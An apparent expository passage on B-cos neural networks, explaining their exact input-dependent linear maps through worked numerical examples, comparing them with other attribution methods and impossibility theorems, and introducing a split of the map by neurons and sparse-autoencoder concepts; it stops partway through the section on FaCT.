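# Input contribution maps and intermediate concepts in B-cos networks: what an exact linear map explains

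## B-cos networks and the linear map behind each output

A B-cos network is a neural network whose output, for any one input, equals a single matrix multiplied by that input. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) introduced the design to make image classifiers explainable, and later papers extended it to text and to graphs such as molecules. A conventional network returns only a class for a photograph, so researchers run a second procedure to estimate which pixels mattered. A B-cos network doesn't need that procedure, because the products of each pixel and its weight in the matrix add up to the class score. These products can be drawn as colours over the photograph to form a heat map that accounts for the whole score.

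Whether such a heat map also explains how the network arrived at the score is a separate question. In a shop where the price of each item depends on what else is in the basket, the receipt would still add up exactly, but a customer could not use it to work out how the shop sets its prices or what the total would have been without one of the items.

A neural network passes vectors (lists of numbers) through a series of layers made up of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the products. In a conventional network, it then adds a constant, the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The last layer of a classifier has one output per class, called a logit, which is the class's score before conversion into a probability. An attribution divides a logit, or any other output, among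 the parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image or the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text. In a single-layer network without biases, attribution would be easy because each pixel's share is its value times its weight. It is harder in deep networks because the weights in the upper layers multiply the outputs of earlier layers rather than the pixels.

### The B-cos unit

The weighted sum inside an ordinary neuron has a geometric reading. For weights w and input x,

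w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w),

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the two: 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles, −1 when they are opposed. So a neuron can produce a large output either because its weights are long or because they point along the input. The B-cos unit closes off the first route and rewards the second. It rescales the weights to length one (written ŵ) and multiplies the weighted sum by a power of the cosine:

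output = (ŵ·x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1).

The designer chooses the exponent B, usually 2 for images. At B = 1 the extra factor disappears, leaving an ordinary linear unit.

Suppose B = 2, ŵ = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4). The input has length 5 and ŵ·x = 3, so the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6 and the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. With B = 1 the same unit would return 3, and with B = 3 it would return 1.08. If the weights were instead (0.6, 0.8), which is the direction of the input, the cosine would be 1 and the unit would return 5 at every value of B. This is the largest output that weights of length one can produce from this input.

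The key step for explanation is to scale the weights by 0.6 instead of the output: (0.6 × ŵ)·x = (0.6, 0)·(3, 4) = 1.8. On this input, the unit behaves exactly like a linear unit with weights (0.6, 0). These weights change with the input because the cosine does. More generally, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, call a function f dynamic-linear if f(x) = W(x)x for some matrix W(x) that depends only on the input and the function's parameters.

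Any function that returns zero for a zero input satisfies this definition, because one can set W(x) = f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² for non-zero x, and multiplying this by x gives f(x). In an image classifier, each pixel's contribution would then be proportional to the square of its value, with the same proportions for every class. The contributions would add up exactly to the output but explain nothing. So if the matrix of a B-cos network is informative, that must be because of how the network builds it.

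### One matrix for the whole network

In a layer with many units, the unit-length weights of each unit, multiplied by that unit's cosine factor, form one row of a matrix W̃(a). Multiplying the layer's input a by this matrix gives the layer's output. For example, suppose the first layer has two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), again with B = 2. On x = (3, 4) the cosines are 0.6 and 0.8, so the layer's matrix has 0.6 and 0.8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the output is (1.8, 3.2). A second layer has one unit with weights (0.6, 0.8), which receives that output. Its cosine is about 0.99, its rescaled weights are about (0.595, 0.793), and its output is about 3.61. Multiplying the matrices of the two layers gives weights of about (0.357, 0.635) on the original input. The first coordinate contributes 0.357 × 3 ≈ 1.07 and the second 0.635 × 4 ≈ 2.54, which add up to the output of 3.61.

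The same multiplication works for any number of layers:

W(x) = W̃_L(a_L) ⋯ W̃_2(a_2) W̃_1(x), with output = W(x)x.

This product is the end-to-end map. Forming it means treating every cosine as a constant (a frozen factor), fixed at the value it took on this input. The network must run forwards first, because the cosines in later layers depend on the outputs of earlier ones. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can also be included in the map. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) notes that adding x to W(x)x is the same as multiplying x by W(x) plus the identity matrix.

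Each class has one row in W(x). The contribution map for a class is the entry-by-entry product of that row and the input, and its entries sum to the class logit. For an image, the contributions are also summed over the colour channels at each pixel. B-cos image models use six channels instead of three: red, green, blue, and one minus each of them. In the usual three-channel encoding, a black pixel is (0, 0, 0), so its contribution is zero whatever the weights are. With the complements added, it becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and can count for or against a class.

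The pictures in the B-cos papers in which an object appears in something like its natural colours show the row of W(x) itself, not the contribution map. To make them, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, keep only the pixels whose total contribution is positive. They then rescale each pair of weights (red and its complement, and so on) to sum to one, which gives a displayable colour, and set each pixel's opacity by the length of its weight vector, with full opacity at the 99.9th percentile. The picture therefore leaves out all negative evidence, and its colours and opacities do not add up to the logit. The papers correctly stress that the picture contains no mask cut from the photograph, but the photograph does affect which pixels are kept, since a contribution is a weight times a pixel value. Böhle and colleagues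 use the contribution map for their measurements, and only that map is exact.

### Why training turns the weights towards the input

The argument that the maps should be readable starts from the bound in the worked example. A B-cos unit can return at most the length of its input, and it reaches that maximum only when its weights point along the input. A stack of such units also has a maximum, which it reaches only if every unit reaches its own. Training that keeps pushing for larger outputs can therefore get them only by turning the weights towards the inputs that should produce a large output. Böhle and colleagues call this alignment pressure. Raising B increases it, because a larger exponent reduces the output of a badly aligned unit more.

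The pressure for larger outputs comes from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The usual loss for classifiers depends only on differences between logits. B-cos networks instead use binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. This loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises and the other logits fall. To keep a network from classifying mainly by ruling out wrong classes, the 2023 paper adds a fixed constant, log(1/(C−1)) for C classes, to each logit before converting it into a probability. With 1,000 classes the constant is about −6.9, so a logit of zero gives a probability of one in a thousand. Wrong classes can then stay near zero while adding little to the loss, but the correct class needs positive contributions to reach a high probability.

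The same paper demonstrates this effect with a single unit that has to separate a red cluster of points from grey ones, in two versions of the problem that differ only in where the grey points lie. At B = 1 the best weights differ greatly between the versions, because a linear classifier sets its weights to cancel the grey points. At high B the best weights are the same in both versions and point at the red cluster. The high-B weights therefore show what the class looks like, unlike the linear classifier's weights, even though those classify well.

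The argument applies less well to large networks. The 2022 models had no normalisation layers (layers that rescale activations to a standard spread), which Böhle and colleagues removed partly to preserve the alignment pressure. Later models brought them back. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) point out in *B-cosification* that when batch normalisation follows a B-cos layer, any overall scaling of the layer's output cancels. Forcing the weights to length one then makes no difference, and they dropped the constraint with consistently good results. But once a later layer rescales everything, a bound on the size of the output no longer forces alignment by itself. The cosine factor still favours well-aligned inputs over poorly aligned ones. Experiments support the argument better. Böhle and colleagues trained one simple network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at values of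 B from 1 to 2.5. As B rose, the rows of W(x) looked more like horses and cars, and scores for locating the right object improved, while accuracy fell from 93.8% at B = 1.25 to 92.4% at B = 2.5.

Conventional ReLU networks also have an exact map. On a given input, each ReLU either passes its value on or blocks it, so the network reduces to W(x)x + b(x), where b(x) collects the effects of the biases. W(x) is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each pixel. Multiplying it by the input gives a long-established attribution called Input×Gradient. Apart from the bias term, its contributions sum to the output just as those of a B-cos map do, but they usually look like noise. Removing the biases makes the sum complete, but the rows of W(x) often remain hard to read.

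Arya and colleagues come close to separating the effect of the algebra from the effect of training. They show that a standard pretrained image network is already a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases. Its first layer expects three colour channels, but they get an equivalent six-channel layer by halving the weights and using the negated halves for the three complementary channels, given the usual centring of the inputs. They could then draw the rows of W(x) in colour for an unmodified network, but the pictures were poor. After they set B to 2, removed the biases and trained for a single epoch (one pass through the training data), the pictures resembled those of networks built as B-cos from the start. A network can therefore have the exact sum, which follows from the algebra, without the legible pictures that come from training.

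### When the sum is exact, and when it is not

Input contributions add up to the logit only if everything in the computation comes from the input. Biases violate this condition, and their effect can be large. Böhle and colleagues trained small residual networks on CIFAR-10 with different normalisation layers, left the biases in, and measured how much of the gap between the top two classes came from the bias term b(x). In some models with batch or instance normalisation, the biases accounted for most of the gap, so a heat map of W(x)x would miss most of what separated the winning class from the runner-up. With layer normalisation the biases did not seem decisive, and with position normalisation they even seemed to favour the runner-up.

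B-cos convolutional networks therefore have no bias terms. Normalisation layers subtract a mean, divide by a standard deviation, multiply by a learned scale and add a learned constant, which must also be removed. Subtracting the mean of the current activations preserves linearity because that mean is a linear function of the input. At test time, however, batch normalisation subtracts a stored average, which acts as a bias, so the designers removed that step too. The division stays as another frozen factor in the linear map.

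A network without bias parameters can still learn a substitute for them. Some of the models in the 2023 paper used image edges, which are present in every picture, to add a large positive amount to all classes at once, and then used the object to subtract from the wrong ones. The contribution maps were still exact, but they highlighted the edges, so they were nearly useless to a person looking for the object. Subtracting the average over all classes made the object visible again. Böhle and colleagues preferred to change the training target for every wrong class from 0 to 1/C, where C is the number of classes, and the resulting maps concentrated on the object.

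Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, raise a different difficulty. The attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, fits the scheme because it multiplies the input by a matrix of attention weights computed from that input. Freezing those weights leaves a linear operation. But a transformer has no built-in representation of token order, so designers add a learned vector, the positional embedding, to each token. A vision transformer thus processes X + E, where X comes from the image and E does not. Part of every logit comes from E, and a map over the image alone omits that part, so the claim that the pixels account for the whole logit does not strictly hold for B-cos vision transformers. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are incomplete, report that the embeddings did not harm the maps in practice, and leave a design without them to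 future work.

Wang and colleagues handle the same problem in text by attributing the prediction to the sum of the word, position and token-type embeddings. The contributions then add up to the full output, but each token's contribution mixes the effects of the word and its position. They also removed the tanh function from the final classification stage because its dynamic weight, tanh(x)/x, becomes numerically unstable near zero. In graph networks, which operate on nodes and the links between them, Groß and colleagues add the features of a link to the messages that pass along it and attribute the output only to the nodes. Link features, like positional embeddings, are added terms that can affect the output, so the node contributions on such graphs need not add up to the full output.

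### From CoDA Nets to graphs, and the cost in accuracy

The idea is slightly older than the B-cos unit. In *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) built networks (CoDA Nets) whose units compute a new weight vector from each input, limit its length to at most one, and take its dot product with that input. The paper already presented the end-to-end map, the contribution map and the argument from bounded outputs. CoDA Nets performed comparably to standard networks on small benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, but they required their own architecture. The B-cos unit of 2022 replaced the computed weight vector with a fixed one and a cosine factor, and it could replace the linear operation in existing designs. Böhle and colleagues found that an earlier study of alternatives to the linear neuron, aimed at performance, had already tried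 an equivalent of B = 2.

The 2023 paper, published in a journal in 2024, added normalisation and attention, which extended B-cos networks to vision transformers. Arya and colleagues then converted pretrained networks, matching the accuracy of B-cos training from scratch 4.7 times faster for one convolutional network and 9 times faster for a small vision transformer. They also converted CLIP, a model that relates images to text. In 2025, Wang and colleagues converted BERT and two related models, which are older, smaller language models that classify text but do not generate it. They used a lower B of 1.5 and combined the conversion with training for the task. Groß and colleagues extended B-cos to graph networks in 2026, but their design so far covers only networks in which each node sums its neighbours' messages.

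How much the constraint lowers accuracy depends on the model and the task. The original figures are now mainly of historical interest. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the 2022 B-cos version of DenseNet-121 scored 73.3%, against 74.4% for the conventional version, and longer training closed the gap. Training and inference also took up to 60% longer. Among the vision transformers of 2023, the smallest lost 10.3 percentage points and the largest 0.7, which suggests that small transformers have less spare capacity. Both comparisons predate conversion, and Arya and colleagues report that converted networks often do better than both B-cos networks trained from scratch and the conventional originals.

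The more recent results outside vision are mixed. B-cos BERT lost about one point on two text tasks and 4.21 points on IMDB film reviews. The graph version's results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both misses and false alarms. Its score fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on NCI1, a set of chemical compounds screened for activity against lung cancer, but rose from 0.86 to 0.93 on handwritten digits turned into graphs.

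## What the algebra of the linear map leaves out

Two papers describe the end-to-end linear map W(x) in ways that seem to conflict. Böhle and colleagues write that it "faithfully summarises" the computations of the whole network. In *FaCT* (2025), which builds on B-cos networks and shares an author with the first paper, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues object that attributions, including B-cos maps, show only where the important parts of an input lie, and not which high-level concepts the network uses. Networks with two inputs and a few units are enough to test both descriptions by hand.

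### Contributions and the effect of a change

On the input (3, 4), the unit with B = 2 and weights (1, 0) from the first worked example returns 1.8. Its frozen weights are (0.6, 0), so the contributions are 1.8 and 0. Although its contribution is 0, the second input lowers the output by turning the input vector away from the weights. If we set it to zero and run the unit again, the cosine rises from 0.6 to 1 and the output rises from 1.8 to 3. This effect occurs entirely through the cosine, which the map treats as a constant.

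This answer is not the only one that meets the requirement that contributions add up to the output, since two other methods give different contributions that also sum to 1.8. The first uses the unit's gradient, which lets the cosine vary and is (0.984, −0.288) at this input. Multiplying it by the input gives contributions of 2.952 and −1.152. The second uses Shapley values, which average the effect of adding each input over all possible orders. These are 2.4 and −0.6 if absent inputs count as zero. Both methods give the second input a negative contribution, as one would expect, since removing that input raises the output.

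If w is a row of W(x) and v is any vector at right angles to x, then (w + v)·x = w·x, so adding v to the row leaves the total unchanged. With two inputs there is only one such direction. At (3, 4) it is (4, −3), and adding 0.096 times this vector to the frozen row gives exactly the gradient. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in six channels has 301,056 input values, so the row can move in 301,055 independent directions without changing the total. Exactness therefore constrains how the credit is divided only very weakly.

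The B-cos row is distinguished by the procedure that produces it, which multiplies the network's own weights by the cosines that occurred. Groß and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it reflects the computation the model actually performed rather than a separately fitted approximation. The row meets that standard, but this does not imply that inputs with large contributions have large effects, or that inputs with no effect get no contribution.

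A slightly larger example shows how far the two can come apart. Take two units with B = 3 and weights (0.866, 0.5) and (0.866, −0.5), add their outputs, and multiply the sum by 0.770. (The graph networks of Groß and colleagues allow fixed linear steps like these between B-cos units.) Each unit returns (ŵ·x)³/‖x‖², and the two cubes add up to

(ŵ₁·x)³ + (ŵ₂·x)³ = 1.299 × x₁‖x‖²,

so the network returns exactly x₁ on every non-zero input. The second input cannot affect the output under any circumstances. Yet the frozen row at (3, 4) is (0.573, 0.320), and the contributions are 1.72 and 1.28. The map is exact, since these sum to 3, and it gives 43% of the credit to an input that the function ignores.

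*SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that B-cos contribution maps satisfy six standard axioms for attributions, but these examples violate three of them. The unit with weights (1, 0) violates the axiom that an input should get a nonzero attribution if changing it alone changes the prediction. The network that returns x₁ violates the axiom that an input should get zero attribution if the model does not depend on it. The same network also violates the axiom that two models computing the same function should receive the same attributions, because an ordinary linear unit with weights (1, 0) computes the same function but gives the second input zero attribution.

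The proof works only because Wolf and colleagues hold the matrix W(x) fixed, as they say. The axioms then hold for the linear function that multiplies any input by that matrix. The network itself is a different function, which equals the linear one at x but generally not at nearby inputs.

### Two networks with the same map

So far the problem has been what a map implies about changes to the input. A map also doesn't determine the network's mechanism, since two networks with the same map can compute their outputs differently.

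Network P is a single unit with B = 2 and weights (0.6, 0.8). The input (3, 4) points in the same direction as the weights, so the output is 5, with contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. Network Q starts with the first layer of the earlier two-layer example, whose two units have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and return (1.8, 3.2) on this input. Each unit's weighted sum uses only one input, but its cosine depends on both. A third unit, with weights (1, 1)/√2, takes these two outputs as its input. Its cosine is about 0.963, and its output is about 3.40. Multiplying the matrices of the two layers gives a row of about (0.409, 0.545), so the original inputs contribute about 1.23 and 2.18.

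In both networks, the first input contributes 36% of the output and the second 64%. Q's row is 0.681 times P's row. Böhle and colleagues divide the logits of their classifiers by a fixed constant during training, and a suitable constant would make the two maps identical. But P measures how closely the input matches the ratio 3:4, whereas Q responds to each input separately and then combines the results. Among positive inputs of a given length, Q's output is highest when the two values are equal.

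The difference appears when the input changes. The table gives each output as a percentage of the same network's output at (3, 4), next to the percentage the frozen row predicts.

| New input | Frozen row, P and Q | Actual output, P | Actual output, Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 36% | 22% | 44% |
| (0, 4) | 64% | 51% | 59% |
| (5, 0) | 60% | 36% | 73% |

At (5, 0), which has the same length as the original input, P keeps 36% of its output and Q about 73%. The frozen row predicts 60% for both.

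A second map, computed at (5, 0), has different rows for the two networks: (0.36, 0.48) for P and (0.5, 0) for Q. In both networks, though, the whole contribution comes from the first input, because the second is zero. Running the networks at (5, 0) is enough to tell P from Q without any map, because their outputs differ there.

This supports Parchami-Araghi and colleagues. The map shows where the evidence is, but not whether the network has one detector for a combination or two detectors whose results it adds. Multiplying the matrices loses this information because many different pairs of matrices have the same product. The product also sums over all paths through the network, so opposing paths through different neurons can cancel.

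### Whether the impossibility theorems apply

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result of this kind for other attribution methods. They consider a user who sees only the attributions at one input and wants to infer how the output would respond to changes in one feature, for example whether it would rise or fall. They treat this as a statistical test between two hypotheses about the model. Sensitivity is how reliably the test rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true, and specificity is how reliably it keeps the first when that is true. Each is measured for the worst-case model that fits the true hypothesis. For the methods and models that the theorem covers, specificity is at most one minus sensitivity, so the test does no better than a coin toss that ignores the attributions.

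The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the output minus the average output over some baseline, such as an all-black image or the training data. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline, have both properties. Because these attributions depend on the baseline, one can choose any behaviour near the input x and then change the function far from x until the attribution takes any desired value. Models that rise near x and models that fall near x can therefore receive identical attributions.

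B-cos maps do not meet these conditions. Their contributions sum to the output itself, which matches the definition of completeness only when the average baseline output is zero. The all-zero vector is such a baseline for a bias-free network, but no real image has that encoding, because each colour and its complement sum to one. Bilodeau and colleagues require completeness for every baseline, and a B-cos map does not use a baseline. B-cos maps also violate linearity. The network that returns x₁ can be written as x₁ plus a function of the second input that is always zero. Linearity therefore requires the second input's contribution to be zero, but the B-cos map assigns it 1.28.

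The theorem also requires a class of models rich enough to contain any chosen local behaviour of one feature, continued elsewhere by a function with two linear pieces. This includes functions that stay at the same non-zero value throughout a region. A B-cos network without biases or normalisation cannot compute such a function, because doubling its input doubles its output. On real images the six-channel encoding loosens this restriction, since a colour and its complement sum to a constant that the network can use. But for B > 1 the units are still not piecewise linear, and an approximate version of the theorem would need its own proof.

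The theorem as stated therefore does not apply to B-cos maps. This does little to defend the maps, since they fall outside the theorem partly because they lack a desirable property, and P and Q show without any theorem that networks with the same map can behave differently. The stronger conclusion, that a user can do no better than chance, remains unproved for B-cos. P and Q are two hand-picked networks, so they don't show how often trained networks would mislead someone who relied on the map.

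Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the methods their theorem covers work on trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and compared the attributions with the results of varying one feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost all cases. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image tests varied single pixels, which is harsh because people read heat maps by region. None of the networks was a B-cos network. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying the question and querying the model directly. If a model's output changes no faster than its input, about 20,000 evaluations can detect whether a 5% change in ten of its features moves the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms.

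Other impossibility results address different problems. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing to groups of features instead. Grouping pixels would not fix the examples above, because the missing effects act through the cosines. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear. Its proof starts from the fact that equally good models can rely on different features, so it concerns agreement between models, whereas a B-cos map describes one trained network.

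### Attention weights and ordinary language models

In a transformer, the frozen factors include the attention weights. An attention layer computes A(X)VX, where X holds the tokens, V is a fixed matrix that turns each token into a value, and A(X) is the matrix of attention weights. The network calculates A(X) by comparing each token's query with the other tokens' keys. The map leaves out this comparison, so it cannot show why a token received attention.

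Suppose an attention layer scores one aspect of a hotel review. The tokens "clean" and "rude" have values of +2 and −2, and a third token, which names the aspect, has a value of 0. If the third token is "room", the attention weights are 0.8 for "clean" and 0.1 for each of the others, so the score is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4. If the third token is "staff", the weights on the two adjectives swap and the score is −1.4. The map correctly shows that "clean" contributed most in the first case and "rude" in the second, but it assigns the third token a contribution of zero in both, even though changing that token reversed the sign of the score.

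In most real transformers, skip connections also carry the third token forward, so it would usually get some share of the output, but that share would not measure its influence on the attention weights. Normalisation raises a similar problem. A bright patch in one corner of an image can increase the standard deviation of a layer's activations and so shrink the contributions of everything else, but the patch's own contribution does not include this effect.

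The design of B-cos vision transformers makes the omission harder to defend. Böhle and colleagues got the best results when they left the query, key and value computations as ordinary linear operations and used a B-cos layer only for the projection that follows. They suspect that this suits the softmax function, which turns the comparison scores into attention weights. But the queries and keys then have no cosine factor of their own to favour alignment, and they enter W(x) only through the attention weights.

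Freezing also works on transformers that were not designed to be explained. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) computed such maps for existing language models with up to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Without retraining the models or changing their outputs, he froze the variance in each normalisation layer, the non-linear gate in each feed-forward layer, and the attention weights, then calculated the matrix that links each input token to the predicted output vector. Multiplying the matrices by the input reproduced the output with a relative error of about one part in a million at standard precision, while the ordinary gradient did not reproduce it.

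Gated units show that the exact linear map is not unique. In Llama 3, a gated unit multiplies Swish(a) by b, where a and b are two weighted sums of the unit's input. Golden freezes Swish(a) and treats b as the variable. But Swish(a) is a times sigmoid(a), so one could also freeze sigmoid(a) × b and treat a as the variable. Both maps would reproduce the output exactly, and nothing in the algebra favours one over the other. Yet if a depended only on one token and b only on another, the first map would attribute the unit's output entirely to the second token, and the alternative would attribute it entirely to the first.

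Golden's matrices contain recognisable content. He used singular value decomposition to find the pairs of input and output directions that contribute most to each matrix, then found the tokens nearest to each direction. A few directions accounted for most of each matrix. When Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most" after the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest output directions corresponded to words such as "most" and "one", and the input directions to words in the prompt such as "bridge" and "Marin".

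Some of this would be true of any exact map. The earlier, uninformative matrix f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² has only one output direction, the prediction, and one input direction, the input. Finding the prediction and the prompt among a map's strongest directions is therefore weak evidence that the map reveals anything about the computation. The weaker directions are more informative because the uninformative matrix has none. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the second-strongest output direction for the token "Marin" corresponded to the names of nearby places, including Stanford, Oakland and Berkeley.

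Golden also used the matrices to steer the models. He took the matrix from a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to a different prompt, and mixed the result into the model's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. These results, which he calls pilot results, show that the matrix's output directions encode something about the bridge. They don't show that the matrix divides credit correctly among the input tokens, because a matrix with only a few strong output directions produces similar output whatever it multiplies.

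He acknowledges that each map holds only at the input for which he computed it, and that the matrix would be extremely different a short distance away. He suggests that this matters less for language models, because their inputs are separate tokens and users don't need to explore anything between them. That is fair for small changes, but questions about text usually concern removing or replacing a token, which is a large change, and the map is even less useful for answering those.

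If ordinary language models have exact maps too, the case for B-cos networks has to rest on what training does to the map.

### What alignment can repair

B-cos researchers reply that alignment restricts which maps can arise. Groß and colleagues argue that the weights in a B-cos map, unlike those of a ReLU network, show the directions the network has learned to respond to. Their argument is mainly about how readable the map is, but a short calculation shows that alignment also helps with the frozen factors.

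For a single unit with a positive cosine c, the gradient differs from the frozen row by

(B − 1) c^(B−1) (ŵ − c x̂),

where x̂ is the input scaled to length one. Relative to the length of the frozen row, this difference is (B − 1) times the sine of the angle between weights and input. In the first example the sine was 0.8, so the part that the map left out was 80% as long as the frozen row. In network P the angle is zero and the two rows are the same. When a unit is fully aligned, its cosine is at its maximum, where small changes to the input barely affect it, so treating it as a constant does no harm.

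Alignment would also remove the difference between P and Q. If Q were trained only to increase its output on (3, 4), both of its first-layer units would turn to (0.6, 0.8), and that output would rise from 3.40 to 7.07. Its output at (5, 0) would then be 36% of its output at (3, 4), the same percentage as for P. In a B-cos network with full alignment everywhere, the examples above would matter much less.

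But no unit can align with every input it receives. At a cosine of 0.1 and B = 2, the missing part of the gradient is about as long as the frozen row. Raising B strengthens the pressure to align, but it also increases the relative error for any given misalignment, through the factor B − 1. The argument also covers only small changes. P is fully aligned at (3, 4), where the map assigns 1.8 to the first input, but removing the second input leaves an output of 1.08.

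A different line of work tries to control this error directly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, study models of the form f(x) = θ(x)·h(x), where h(x) lists the features used for the explanation and θ(x) gives each of them a weight. When the features are the raw inputs, this is the same form as one row of a B-cos map. They warn that if θ can be any function, such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. So they add a stability condition. Around every input x₀ there must be a neighbourhood and a constant L such that

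‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖.

In words, the weights may change only in proportion to the features.

A single B-cos unit with B = 2 satisfies this condition at every input except the all-zero one, because the absolute value of its cosine changes smoothly with the input's direction, apart from a harmless kink at zero. But the condition allows any finite L, and the unit in the first example meets it while giving zero credit to an input that matters. Networks that take the larger output of two B-cos units, as some in the 2023 paper do, can violate the condition where the larger output switches from one unit to the other, since the row may jump there.

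As well as relying on the condition, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a training penalty on the distance between the model's gradient and the gradient it would have if θ were constant. For raw inputs, this is the distance between the gradient and the frozen row, which is 0.48 in the first example and zero for P. The penalty pushes the model to behave like its linear summary near each input, but reduces accuracy somewhat if the designer weights it heavily. B-cos training has no such term. Böhle and colleagues deliberately use the architecture rather than an extra loss to produce alignment, and any agreement between gradient and map is a by-product.

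### What a summary of one input can claim

The remaining reply is that nobody claimed the matrix was more than a summary for one input. Böhle and colleagues say throughout that the matrix depends on the input, and for this reason Wolf and colleagues list the lack of a global explanation as a limitation of B-cos networks. On this view, it is unfair to test a map for (3, 4) by running the network on (5, 0).

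The reply is correct about the algebra. W(x) combines everything the layers did to this input into one matrix, and no exact map could guarantee more about other inputs. But people usually want an explanation for reasons that go beyond that input. Someone who asks whether a classifier relied on the snow behind a wolf normally wants to know what it would have done with a different picture, one without the snow.

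Restricting the claim to one input does not recover the mechanism either. At (3, 4) itself, P has a single unit that matches the whole pattern, while Q has two units that output 1.8 and 3.2 and a third that combines them. The contributions are 36% and 64% in both. So Böhle and colleagues are right if "summarises" refers to the combined effect of the layers on this input, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues are right that the result leaves out the intermediate steps.

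## Splitting the map into neurons and learned concepts

Splitting the product of the layers' matrices at a chosen layer recovers some of the intermediate steps. This gives two matrices, one that maps the pixels to the outputs of that layer's neurons and one that maps those outputs to the logits.

Let a be the vector of neuron outputs at layer l, M(x) the product of the frozen matrices up to that layer, and T(a) the product of the matrices after it. Then a = M(x)x, the network's output is T(a)a, and W(x) = T(a)M(x). For a class c, the last equation reads

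w_c = t_c1 m_1 + t_c2 m_2 + ⋯ + t_cn m_n.

Here w_c is the class's row of W(x), m_j is neuron j's own input map (its row of M(x)), and t_cj is the weight from neuron j to the class. The class's map is therefore a weighted sum of the neurons' maps. Multiplying both sides by x gives a second sum:

logit_c = t_c1 a_1 + t_c2 a_2 + ⋯ + t_cn a_n.

Each term is one neuron's contribution to the logit, and these contributions are exact in the same sense as those of the pixels.

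Suppose a layer has two neurons with maps (2, 1) and (2, 0), and a class weights them by +1 and −1. The class's map is (2, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1). On the input (1, 1) the neurons return 3 and 2, so the logit is 1, and the contribution map assigns all of it to the second pixel. The first pixel's contribution is zero, although it supplied two thirds of the first neuron's output and all of the second's. Splitting the map by neuron shows that this pixel contributes +2 through the first neuron and −2 through the second, which cancel.

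The map correctly gives a pixel zero when its contributions through different neurons cancel, but it also gives zero to a pixel that no neuron uses. This matters when checking whether an X-ray classifier responds to a hospital's stamp in the corner of the image. If the stamp raises the score for a diagnosis through one neuron and lowers it through another, the map can be blank at the stamp on an image where the two effects cancel, even though the stamp would affect the result on images where they don't.

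The split can also distinguish networks that have the same map. At (3, 4), the two inputs get 36% and 64% of the credit in both network Q and its fully aligned version. In Q, each first-layer unit draws on a single input, and the two units contribute 36% and 64%. In the aligned version, each unit draws on both inputs and contributes half. The split therefore shows whether a network has detectors for separate inputs or for a combination. Like the map, it describes only one input point and relies on frozen factors.

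### Why single neurons make a poor basis

A list of neuron contributions is useful only if someone can say what each neuron responds to. Often nobody can, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space, which works as long as only a few features are present at a time.

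For example, a layer with two neurons could store three features, snow, wheels and fur, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The first neuron returns 1 for snow and −0.5 for wheels or fur, so its contribution to a logit mixes all three. Measuring the activations along the three directions would separate the features, provided only one is present.

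The choice of axes also affects the cancellation above. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, describe neurons as basis-dependent for this kind of reason. If we describe the layer by a_1 − a_2 and a_2 instead of a_1 and a_2, the logit equals a_1 − a_2, and a_2 has a weight of zero. The input map of a_1 − a_2 is (0, 1), so the first pixel no longer has positive and negative contributions that cancel. Neurons differ from other axes in that a B-cos layer computes a separate cosine for each neuron, but this doesn't make them interpretable.

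### How FaCT builds concepts into the network

FaCT replaces neurons with concepts, which are directions learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. For each concept k, the encoder computes the dot product of a weight vector e_k with the original vector a and replaces negative results with zero, which gives the concept's activation z_k. The decoder multiplies each z_k by a direction d_k and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts so that this sum is close to a while few of the activations are non-zero.

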